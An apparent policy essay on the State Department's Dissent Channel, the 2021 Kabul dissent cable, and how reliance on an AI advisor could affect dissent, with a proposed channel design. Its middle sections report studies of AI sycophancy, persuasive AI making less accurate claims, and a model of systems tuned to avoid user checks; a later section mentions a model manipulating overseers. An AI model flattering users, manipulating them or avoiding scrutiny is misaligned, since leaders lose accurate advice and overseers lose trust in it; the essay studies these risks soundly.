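Hannah Gurman wrote in The Nation that few of the hundreds of messages directly affected the policies they protested. She sees the channel mainly as a way to contain dissent, and a 2013 Foreign Service Journal article by a dissenter who chose to resign instead quotes her comparison of it to a steam valve. The historian Seth Offenbach finds her argument convincing but calls it "an impressive feat" that she located several of the memos at all, so she was generalizing from a small part of the record.

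Boyatt argues that dissent inside a bureaucracy must be institutionalized to be effective. His example is a Securities and Exchange Commission employee who warned of Bernard Madoff's fraud years before it collapsed but was ignored. The example shows that informal warnings can fail, but Boyatt's own formal warning failed too.

These writers disagree partly about what counts as success. Gurman mostly asks whether dissenters got the policies they wanted, while Berndt and Holzer count much smaller effects. The critics are probably right that reversals are very rare, because a dissenter who had reversed a major decision would be famous by now. Berndt and Holzer may well be right about the smaller effects, and they know the files better than the critics do. But Holzer used to run the channel, and readers cannot check the examples she has in mind.

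### Why nobody can calculate a success rate

Dividing the known successes by 404 would not give a reliable success rate, because the known cases are a poor sample. Most messages are secret, and failures probably become public more often than successes, since authors have a reason to go to a reporter when they lose and to keep quiet and let the Secretary take the credit when they win. The cables on Syria, the travel ban and USAID all became public, and none achieved what its signers wanted.

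The cases that become public could make dissent look less successful than it is. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 of 400 messages influenced policy, a success rate of 10%. If one failure in ten became public but only one success in fifty did, the public would hear of about 36 failures and one success, and would put the rate at under 3%.

Awards have the opposite bias, because AFSA honors dissents that people admire and describes in its citations what they achieved. Much of what is known about Holmes and Camper comes from their awards. According to Berndt and Holzer, many of the awards go to people who dissented outside the channel, as the Bosnia group did, so even a complete list of winners would provide little information about the channel.

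The channel also gets the hardest cases, because the rules reserve it for disagreements that ordinary routes could not handle. The Office of the Historian's *The Erosion of Transparency, 1978–1985* describes a typical one. In 1980 department officials insisted on re-reviewing 18 volumes of historical documents that earlier reviewers had already cleared. The department's historians appealed through ordinary routes and the Dissent Channel, and lost both times. However fair the channel is, the next official will usually reject an argument that several others have already rejected.

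The channel could also be useful when no one sends a message through it, though a count of messages would not include this effect. An ambassador who knows that an officer can bypass the embassy may let a critical cable through to avoid a formal dissent.

Some dissenters are wrong, so a very high success rate would be worrying. A low rate would not make the channel worthless. If 2% of messages changed an important policy, nine messages a year would produce one success every five or six years. One success as important as a better evacuation of Kabul would easily justify the time officials spent on all the other messages.

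### What data would help

POGO recommends that each year agencies report how often employees use their dissent channels, summarize each concern and how the agency resolved it, and report any claims of retaliation. These reports would largely fix the problem of selective leaks, but they would not show whether a policy changed because of the dissent or for some other reason.

To judge how often dissent has changed policy, researchers would need to know what each dissenter asked for, which other routes the dissenter had tried, what leaders were already planning when the message arrived, and what those leaders did over the next few years. They would also want to compare these cases with similar disputes in which nobody used the channel. The department could help by asking the official who made each decision to record, in confidence, whether the message had changed anything. Officials might flatter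 themselves in these notes, but a note written at the time is better evidence than a recollection thirty years later.

Historians could start now with the early dissents and replies that the department has declassified and put on its website. Two researchers could separately write down what each message asked for before looking up what happened, then search the declassified records of the decision for evidence that the message influenced it. Even a complete set of messages would leave the underlying success rate quite uncertain. If 5 of the roughly 150 foreign policy messages sent by 1991 had reversed a decision, the 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from about 1% to 8%.

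## What changes when the main advisor is an AI system

A bypass channel helps because a message can go around the officials who would soften it. The channel works only if the dissenter's knowledge doesn't come from those officials.

If a leader's staff use the same AI system that the leader consults more than any other source, then the leader, a possible dissenter, and the official handling the dissent may all base their beliefs on it. An officer can use the Dissent Channel to get a message past an ambassador, but cannot easily correct an AI system from which the officer also learned the facts.

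The effect on dissent depends on who relies on the system:

- Only the leader uses it.
- The staff who might dissent use it too.
- The office that runs the channel also uses it to sort, summarize or answer dissents.

### AI inside the State Department

State Department staff already use AI widely. *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout* (Smith, 2026) reports that StateChat, an internal chatbot launched in 2024, had more than 62,000 users by June 2026. The Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work* projects that the tool will save nearly 2 million hours in 2026, and users report saving about two hours a week. At that rate, about 19,000 weekly users would account for all the projected savings, so many of the 62,000 probably use it only occasionally.

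Staff use StateChat, the department's AI chatbot, to draft emails, transcribe notes and analyze cables. In March 2025 an official told reporters that the department was loading cables into it so that employees could ask when American officials had last met someone or what they had said around the world (FedScoop's *Mobile app, cable queries among planned expansions of State Department’s AI chatbot* (2025)). Employees wrote an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023, far more than any official could read. The cable system also has its own AI tools. The State Department's *AI Inventory* (2024) lists models that identify a cable's topics, analyze its sentiment and recommend addressees to its author.

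StateChat can handle sensitive but not classified information, so nobody could properly have put the classified Kabul cable into it. These accounts also don't describe a Secretary who relies on StateChat or an office that uses it on dissents. Applying the three cases to the Kabul warning therefore means imagining a system that is more widely trusted and has access to classified information.

When advisors share a common source, a change to it can affect every user at about the same time, which no single ambassador in a human layer could bring about. In March 2026, after President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using products from the AI company Anthropic, the department moved StateChat from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) reports that the change set the chatbot's data back from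 June 2025 to May 2024. Every user lost thirteen months of built-in knowledge at about the same time, though users can fill some of the gap by giving the chatbot newer documents.

### When only the leader uses the system

Suppose that in July 2021 Antony Blinken had an AI system as his main advisor and nobody else at the department used it. The embassy staff would still have seen the Taliban advance, written their cable and got it to him the same day, and he would still have had the authority to act, so the first four conditions of a working bypass would have held.

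Blinken might then have asked the system whether the signers were right. By his account, every intelligence assessment predicted that the Afghan government would hold Kabul through the end of the year. A system that drew on those assessments would probably have answered that the signers were too pessimistic. Such an answer puts the fifth condition at risk, that the reader weighs the message on its merits.

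This might have been no worse than what happened, since Blinken trusted the same assessments without any AI. One reason to expect worse is sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 online posts about personal disputes in which other readers had judged the author to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the author in 51% of them.

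The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who got a less agreeable one, and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted the sycophantic version more and rated its answers 9% higher in quality. Those answers were less likely to mention the other person in the dispute, who would be the dissenter in the case of a Secretary reading a dissent.

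The experiment compared two kinds of AI advice, so it cannot show whether AI advice is worse than none. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) did include a group with no AI in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. After saying which way they were leaning, participants either chatted with an AI system for a few minutes or went straight to their decision, depending on a random draw.

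The chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's study was sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised favored the user's leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without the chat. On questions with correct answers, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. Most of the 249 experts they surveyed had expected AI advice to push people further apart. Users probably learned something from the chatbot and discounted the agreement they had come to expect. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more supportive, the favorable share rose to 77% and the convergence almost disappeared.

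The two experiments are compatible, since ordinary AI advice can be better than no advice and less sycophantic advice could be better still. Their findings about user preferences are also compatible. Participants in the first study preferred a sycophantic chatbot to one that challenged them, and those in the second slightly preferred the ordinary chatbot to the extra-supportive one, so people may like roughly the amount of agreement they now get.

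Participants in the second study also became more confident in their decisions. This is harmless when the advice is right, but a Secretary who grows more confident in a wrong forecast has less reason to prepare for the alternative. The department lacked that preparation in Kabul.

How a leader checks advice may also matter. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, define an answer as sycophantic if it is closer to what the user already believes than the system's best estimate is. If a Secretary expects Kabul to hold until late December and the system's best estimate is mid-September, an answer of early November would be sycophantic, and an answer of early August would be an exaggeration.

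In one mathematical model, a company wants its AI system to look as reliable as advertised on a subject where it is less reliable. If users check surprising answers much more often than expected ones, the company does best with a system that is sycophantic on some questions, because agreeable answers attract fewer checks. If users check every answer equally often, exaggeration serves the company better than honesty, because bold answers look like the work of a better-informed system. The model is theoretical and does not show that any company behaves this way. But a busy Secretary could easily fall into the habit of uneven checking it describes, by asking aides to verify only the answers that contradict current policy.

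The Secretary might also ask the system to rebut the dissent. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a 200-word message GPT-4o had written. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

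A dissenter makes the case in a written message. The signers in Kabul had four pages, while an AI system could keep answering the Secretary's questions all evening. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence, and that the methods that made them more persuasive made their claims less accurate. A Secretary who asks for the best rebuttal to a dissent could therefore get a long list of claims, some of them false, from the source he would normally use to check them. If he asked for the best case for the dissent instead, the system's persuasiveness would help the signers.

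None of these experiments involved a head of government or a cabinet secretary. The participants chatted for a few minutes, mostly about small sums of money, private quarrels or policies they had no power to set. A leader might use one system for years, may be able to have it reconfigured, and has aides who can object to its advice. Sycophancy could therefore affect leaders more or less than it affected the participants. Leaders have long experience of flattery and may discount it well, and in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment the choices of people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those of other participants. But some leaders have grown used to agreement and may assume that an adviser who agrees with them is a good one.

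### When the staff use it too

Suppose the embassy in Kabul and the desks in Washington had also used Blinken's system. An officer who asked it how long the Afghan government would last would have got much the same answer as the Secretary. The first condition, that someone notices the error, would then be less likely to be met.

The embassy staff in Kabul could talk to Afghan officials and visa applicants, so they would probably still have seen the collapse coming and might well have sent their dissent. A desk officer in Washington who read the system's summaries instead of the cables would have had much less evidence to weigh against its forecast. A dissent like the letter from the nine Washington specialists who backed the Dhaka telegram would therefore be less likely than one from an embassy.

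An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose staff notice an error with probability 0.9, someone who notices it writes with probability 0.5, and the channel delivers the message with probability 0.95. A dissent then arrives

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.95 ≈ 43%

of the time. If shared reliance on the system cuts noticing to 0.3, the figure falls to 14%. Nobody has blocked a message or punished an author, so an inspector who examined the channel would find nothing wrong with it.

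The channel's average performance could hide the damage. Suppose only one policy error in ten comes from the system, and staff still notice 90% of the rest. A dissent would then arrive for 40% of all errors, barely less than before, but still for only 14% of the system's own errors. A leader who relies on the same system is unlikely to catch those errors alone.

A leader would also learn less from the number of signatures. By the formula for correlated opinions, 23 signers whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 provide as much information as about seven independent judgments. If they all rely on one system and the correlation rises to 0.5, they provide less than two would. Giving the staff a different company's system would help only to the extent that its errors differed from the first system's.

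The convergence that Conlon and Schwardmann found is a drawback here, because fewer people will disagree strongly enough to dissent if AI advice draws those with opposite leanings together. When the system is right, this avoids pointless arguments. But the researchers could measure accuracy only on questions with known answers, and in July 2021 nobody knew when Kabul would fall.

Officers who do notice an error may also consult the system before they write a dissent. Smith reports that StateChat now includes a tool that answers questions from the Foreign Affairs Manual, so an officer might use it to check whether a subject qualifies for the Dissent Channel. A wrong answer could lead the officer not to submit the dissent.

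Some officers may fear that the department can see what they ask StateChat. An official told FedScoop that the department monitors the tool continuously. He seems to have meant its performance, but a nervous officer may take it differently. The department has also used StateChat to help choose promotion panel members, though a spokesperson said that the evaluations "will not be done by AI", according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *US State Department cable says agency using AI*. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the tool to find dissenters, but the fear alone could make officers less likely to write a dissent.

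### When it also handles the dissents

In the remaining case, the Policy Planning Staff uses the system to sort incoming dissents, summarize them for the Secretary and draft the replies. This threatens the third condition, that nothing stops or rewrites the message before it arrives.

Officials sent the Kabul cable to their superiors the same day. An AI system that ranked dissents by urgency might have ranked the warning low because intelligence assessments were more optimistic. The screening tool at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission carries a similar risk. An AI system might also have treated the cable's complaints about visas and evacuation planning as management problems, which the channel's rules mostly exclude.

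A summary can weaken a dissent even if it includes every recommendation. According to Michael McCaul, officials' summary of the Kabul cable lost the cable's urgency. An AI system that had learned to write like a typical department memorandum might remove the urgency from every dissent. In the invented example, if the probability of delivery falls from 0.95 to 0.5 and the probability of noticing stays at 0.3, a dissent arrives only 7.5% of the time.

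None of this requires the system to deceive anyone deliberately, but relying on an AI system would make failures harder to trace. An official who suppresses a dissent usually knows it, and the Inspector General can question that official under the existing rules. If a system ranks a message forty-third and nobody reads that far, the failure may go unnoticed.

The written reply would also become weaker evidence that anyone had weighed the dissent, because an AI system can produce a point-by-point answer in seconds. If an AI system had drafted the reply to the signers in Kabul, they could have received four careful pages about the Afghan army's strength without any official having considered whether the dissenters were right. A dissenter might find such a reply more satisfying than the evasive ones former employees describe, and would then have less reason to keep pressing.

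Timing, the sixth condition, would improve. Salman Ahmed was not an expert on Afghanistan, but a capable system could have briefed him the afternoon the cable arrived and drafted the questions for the Pentagon about visa applicants' employment records.

### An advisor with no career to protect

There is a good case that an AI advisor would help dissent more than hurt it. Officials soften bad news partly because they want promotions or have to keep working with the ambassador. An AI system has no promotion to lose, and it can search thousands of cables a day for any that contradict the rest.

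An AI advisor could itself serve as a bypass. If it reads the embassy's original reports and brings an unwelcome fact to the Secretary 70% of the time, independently of the six layers in the earlier example, the chance that the fact arrives rises from 26% to 78%. Nobody needs the courage to write a dissent, so the second condition matters much less.

In the Kabul case, an AI system with access to the drafts of Diplomatic Security's "watered down" warnings could have shown Blinken the original wording beside the final version. He could also have asked it whether any plan covered an evacuation from a city under Taliban control. The department had never made such a plan, so an accurate answer might have done more good than the dissent did.

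These benefits depend on the Secretary asking and on the system having the documents. It cannot find a warning that an ambassador talked an officer out of writing down. The system may also have helped write some of the documents. The department adds standard instructions to employees' questions, and according to FedScoop these might begin "you are a mid-career professional at the State Department". If officers use the system to draft cables, it may supply the cautious phrasing that superiors used to add. It could later retrieve those cables as evidence of what the embassy thinks.

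People can still influence an AI system's advice even though it has no career to protect. Its developer may train it on the approval of users, who tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Officials choose the company that supplies it, write its standard instructions and decide which files it can search. An official who controls those settings could affect the answers that everyone in the department receives, whereas an ambassador can soften the cables from one embassy.

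Officials who decide which documents an AI advisor can search could do harm even when they follow the rules. Because dissents are confidential, a careful administrator would keep them out of a chatbot that the whole department can search. If the Secretary then asked that chatbot whether anyone at the department disagreed with a policy, its answer would leave out the dissents.

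## Building a dissent channel around an AI advisor

A channel for contesting an AI advisor has to work even when the person who writes the dissent, the people who handle it and the leader all rely on that advisor. Writers on related problems have proposed several parts of such a channel.

### Dissent inside a government AI project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) covers a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of thinking. Because technical staff would probably be the first to notice a dangerous model, the paper proposes a dissent channel for them, based on those of the State Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Energy Department.

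Both employees and contractors could use the channel. As at the NRC, a three-person panel would reach a finding, and dissenters could use a surrogate or appeal the finding. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers this design to the State Department's reporting mechanism because disputes over whether a model is safe are mostly technical.

The paper also proposes an emergency pause that would let any member of the technical staff stop a training run, the process that builds a model, by telling one designated contact. The staff member might then have to justify the pause within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The contact would not interact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. A board of technical experts would have to approve, by a supermajority, any step that is hard to reverse, such as restarting training after a pause.

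Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a saboteur could abuse the pause, but an hour's pause mostly wastes computing time. At the State Department, a junior diplomat who could stop foreign policy for an hour might delay an evacuation flight. Isolating the contact would work better there, because the person who receives dissents about an AI advisor could do so without using the advisor.

The paper relaxes that isolation for the team that estimates the risk of catastrophe, which could use the project's own models for its forecasts if the board agreed. If those models underestimated their own dangers, the team might too.

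### Power over how decisions are prepared

In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) argues that leaders can keep their formal authority while losing most of their power to whoever selects the documents, drafts the decisions and defines success. In Ming China, for example, the Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of prime minister in 1380 to rule alone, but he could not answer every report from the provinces. Secretaries began attaching a slip with a proposed reply to each report. The emperor could always write his own reply, but approving the draft took far less work, so the draft in effect became the decision.

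AI drafting creates the same imbalance, because an official can approve a fluent memorandum in a moment but may have to redo the work to check it. Niu adds that an official who overrides the system and turns out to be wrong takes all the blame, while one who follows it can point to its reliability. A Secretary of State who acted on a dissent against the system's advice would risk the same blame.

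Niu tested a related idea on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. After a government expanded its online services, a public database was less likely to record any AI failure in that country the following year. The result is based on 80 observations and is significant only at the 10% level. A second version of the test reached the 5% level but used only six countries. Niu acknowledges that these governments may have had fewer failures. The test also measures publicity, not whether leaders lost control of decisions, so the argument depends mainly on its logic and the historical cases.

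Niu proposes four remedies:

- The system keeps a log of the documents it retrieved but left out of an important answer, with the reasons.
- Before approving a high-stakes draft, an official must ask for more evidence, inspect the sources or write down a rationale.
- The people who can block a system's release are independent of those who build it and improve its scores.
- Each important recommendation comes with a counter-argument, and someone records a ruling between the two.

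The log would be valuable, but it can list only documents the system searched. If administrators had kept confidential dissents out of the files, the log would not show the omission. The required rationale could become a formality, especially if officials let the AI system write it. Niu doubts that private companies would adopt such delays voluntarily and looks to regulation and government purchasing rules. The State Department could require the delays in its contract for an AI advisor.

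### Katyal's case for internal checks

*Toward Internal Separation of Powers* (Katyal, 2006) argued that Congress had largely stopped checking the President after the attacks of September 11, 2001, so the executive branch needed checks of its own. Neal Katyal, a law professor, wanted career officials to have better job protection and agencies to have overlapping duties, so that State and Defense would have to persuade each other. Katyal also praised the Dissent Channel and wrote that people who use it are often promoted rather than retaliated against. The reprisals in Melbourne and Dublin suggest that this was too optimistic.

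Katyal's most useful point for an AI advisor is about the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which both advises the President and settles legal disputes between agencies. Katyal wrote that "no one wants an advisor who has ruled against him as an adjudicator", so the office is tempted to tell the President what he wants to hear. Katyal proposed a separate Director of Adjudication, whose rulings the President could override.

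An AI system that advised the Secretary and also assessed dissents would be reviewing objections to its own advice. Its developer would want to keep the contract, and the officials who chose the system would want to protect their reputations. If State and Defense both relied on the same system, each would also be less of a check on the other.

In Katyal's *Internal separation of powers*, the longer version of the essay, the President keeps the final say, but reports to Congress make it harder to override the internal checks. Relying on Congress is a weak point, since the whole argument starts from Congress's failure to act. Katyal partly answers this by suggesting that the minority party in Congress could hold its own hearings.

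### Reporting a danger and contesting advice

California's SB 53 already requires some AI companies to run an internal process for anonymous reports. The law applies this requirement to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Certain employees can use the process if they believe in good faith that their company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. The process also covers violations of the law's transparency rules.

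The company must update the author every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those the author accuses of wrongdoing. Starting in 2027, the state's Attorney General must send the Governor and legislature an anonymized annual summary of employees' reports. The State Department's rules include none of these requirements.

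The protections have gaps. Only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of serious safety incidents have a clear right to use the process. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law does not explicitly bar a company from trying to identify an anonymous author. An author who acts in good faith but lacks "reasonable cause" for their belief may use the process and still have no claim under this law if the company retaliates. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though employees can also sue.

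SB 53 would be little help to someone who thought an AI advisor was wrong. Under the law's definition, a catastrophic risk must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also help create a weapon of mass destruction, commit a serious crime without human supervision, or escape control. An AI system that gave a Secretary the wrong forecast that Kabul would hold until December would do none of these, and the definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The law protects the developer's employees, not the officials who use its product.

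Ordinary whistleblower laws would not fill the gap, because bad advice usually isn't illegal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that these laws did little for AI company employees who spoke out in 2024, because the risks they feared weren't illegal either.

Reporting a danger also needs a different process from contesting advice. An investigator can often check whether a company ignored a dangerous test result without knowing who reported it. Someone who contests advice may not be accusing anyone. Whoever reads the dissent has to weigh its evidence against the advisor's before a deadline, and it helps to know what the dissenter was in a position to see. Monthly updates may suit an investigation, but they could be too slow for a warning like the embassy's, which came 33 days before Kabul fell.

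### What a dissent tells the leader

How seriously a leader should take a dissent depends on how often staff dissent when the advisor is right. Suppose, for illustration, that the advisor errs in 5% of decisions, and that staff dissent from 40% of its errors and 2% of its sound decisions. Out of 1,000 decisions, 50 are errors, and staff dissent from 20 of them. They also dissent from 19 of the 950 sound decisions. So 20 of the 39 dissents, or about 51%, are about actual errors.

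In general, if e is the advisor's error rate, h the share of errors that draw a dissent and f the share of sound decisions that do, the chance that a dissent signals an error is

eh / (eh + (1 − e)f)

If f rises from 2% to 10%, there are 95 false alarms instead of 19, and the chance that the advisor is wrong falls to 17%. This is still more than three times the advisor's usual error rate, so it justifies a quick check, but a leader would rarely reverse a decision on that alone.

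Flooding does more damage when the leader's time is limited. A leader who has time to study 40 dissents could read all 39 in the original example, including the 20 that point to real errors. With 115 dissents and no way to tell which are good, the same leader would see only about seven of those 20. AI makes flooding easier because anyone can use it to write a polished four-page objection in minutes. An official who wanted to discredit the channel could encourage weak dissents.

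Restraint helps only if it removes more bad dissents than good ones. If fear of reprisal halved both h and f, 51% of dissents would still identify real errors, but only 10 of the 50 errors would draw a dissent. The leader would see fewer dissents of the same quality and might think the channel was working well.

Reliance on the same system also makes a dissent weaker evidence of an error. If it cut h to a third of its original value, as in the earlier example of staff noticing fewer errors, only 26% of dissents would correspond to an actual error. Niu's routine counter-argument has a different limitation. It accompanies every important recommendation, so its presence is no evidence that a particular recommendation is wrong. The leader would have to rely on its content, and a counter-argument from the same system may miss the same facts as the recommendation.

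### A design from the six conditions

Suppose the State Department gave its Secretary an AI advisor and wanted all six conditions of a working bypass to hold.

To notice the advisor's errors, some staff would need facts from outside the system. Embassy officers would keep meeting people and reading original cables. A small group in Washington would write its own forecasts on the most important questions before seeing the advisor's, because a forecast written afterward would provide little independent evidence.

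The channel would also need people who are willing to write, but not so many objections that it floods. The department could let employees file through a surrogate, as the NRC does, and ask each author for one page on what they know, how they know it and what the advisor seems to have missed. The one-page requirement would discourage casual objections without threatening anyone. The department should also forbid supervisors to search employees' questions to the advisor for signs of dissent.

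Human handlers, not the AI system, would carry each message from author to reader, so that the Inspector General could question someone if a message went missing. The reader would see the original before any summary. The handlers would screen messages without consulting the advisor, following the rule that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for the pause contact. Even 100 four-page dissents a year would give the reader only about eight pages a week.

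Each decision paper would name the person who can reverse the decision, and dissents would go to that person. Under this rule, the 1971 Dhaka telegram would have gone to Nixon.

An official who neither runs the advisor nor helped choose it would prepare the reply, to make it more likely that the reader weighs the dissent on its merits. This follows Katyal's argument about the Office of Legal Counsel. The official could use AI to find documents, but would have to identify which evidence for the advice came from outside the advisor. The leader would want to know if there was none.

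Hard-to-reverse decisions would wait a few days after a dissent, unless the leader lifted the hold in writing. The hold should not block steps that keep options open, such as planning an evacuation. A hold would not have helped the Kabul signers, who wanted the department to act sooner, so the deadline for a reply should also depend on the time available. If the deadline were a quarter of the time the signers thought remained, their July 13 warning of a collapse soon after August 31 would have needed an answer by about July 25. The existing rules gave the department until at least August 24 to reply.

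Finally, an outside body, such as the Inspector General or a few cleared congressional staff, would see how many dissents arrived, how many the handlers rejected, how long the replies took and what happened to each decision. Authors would be more willing to write if they knew someone would notice a missing message. The body would need technical expertise to judge the cases. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* makes the same point about California's Attorney General, whose office has said it is hiring an AI expert.

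The number of dissents alone could mislead the outside body. Niu argues that an administration with no failures can look the same from outside as one that hides them. Similarly, a lack of dissents might mean that the advisor is doing well or that staff aren't reporting its errors. The department could run exercises in which staff receive advice containing known errors, then count how many they report. If they reported only two out of twenty, a lack of real dissents would be poor evidence that the advisor was doing well. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the department already rehearses sending its most urgent cables, aiming to deliver them in under ten minutes.

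### Objections

The better the advisor's record, the more foolish its critics will look, and the more often they will be wrong. If the advisor errs in 1% of decisions and the other original figures stay the same, only 17% of dissents will point to a real error. This is a good reason to defer more often to a good advisor.

However, the advisor's average error rate can hide weakness on unusual questions. Suppose one decision in twenty is unusual, and the advisor errs in 10% of those but only 0.5% of routine ones. Its overall error rate is still about 1%, but it is wrong in 69% of the unusual decisions that draw a dissent. The department should therefore keep separate scores for different kinds of questions, though a useful record on rare questions will take years to build. It should also record the leader's reasons for following the advisor over a dissent, so that following the advisor is not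 automatically the safe choice.

Human review is slower than AI, and the gap may grow. Hastings-Woodhouse estimates that AI research moving 30 times faster could need 30 times as many hours of human oversight, or more, and wants a hard limit on the speed-up. A Secretary in a crisis cannot slow events down in the same way. But people would need to review only the contested decisions (39 in 1,000 in the original example) and could delay only those that are hard to reverse. Dissents can also be delivered quickly. The government's system for critical intelligence warnings, set up in 1959, cut their delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour in its first year. A dissent channel will not help when a leader has only minutes to decide, so staff would have to challenge the plans for such cases in advance.

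Staff who rely on an AI system may also lose the skill to judge its advice. Writing independent forecasts would give some of them practice, and scoring the forecasts would show whether their skill was fading. Practice may not be enough if the advisor becomes better than people at every kind of judgment, but staff could still supply facts it lacks. An officer who has just heard from an Afghan commander that his soldiers plan to surrender can correct the system without reasoning better than it does. Over time, staff might use the channel less to dispute the system's reasoning and more to report information it doesn't have.

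The hardest objection to answer is that a leader who prefers the AI advisor can ignore any dissent channel. POGO cites a 2013 study for the NRC that identified leaders' commitment as arguably the most important factor in an effective dissent process. Congress could give a panel binding authority, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for the AGI project's board, but an unelected panel should not be able to overrule a President on foreign policy.

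The best reply is that the design would make it harder to secretly ignore a dissent. The leader would have to sign a reason for rejecting it, and the outside body would see the decision and what followed. Congress could put these duties in law so that a Secretary could not remove them by rewriting the manual. A leader could still leave the dissent unread and sign a reason that the advisor had written.
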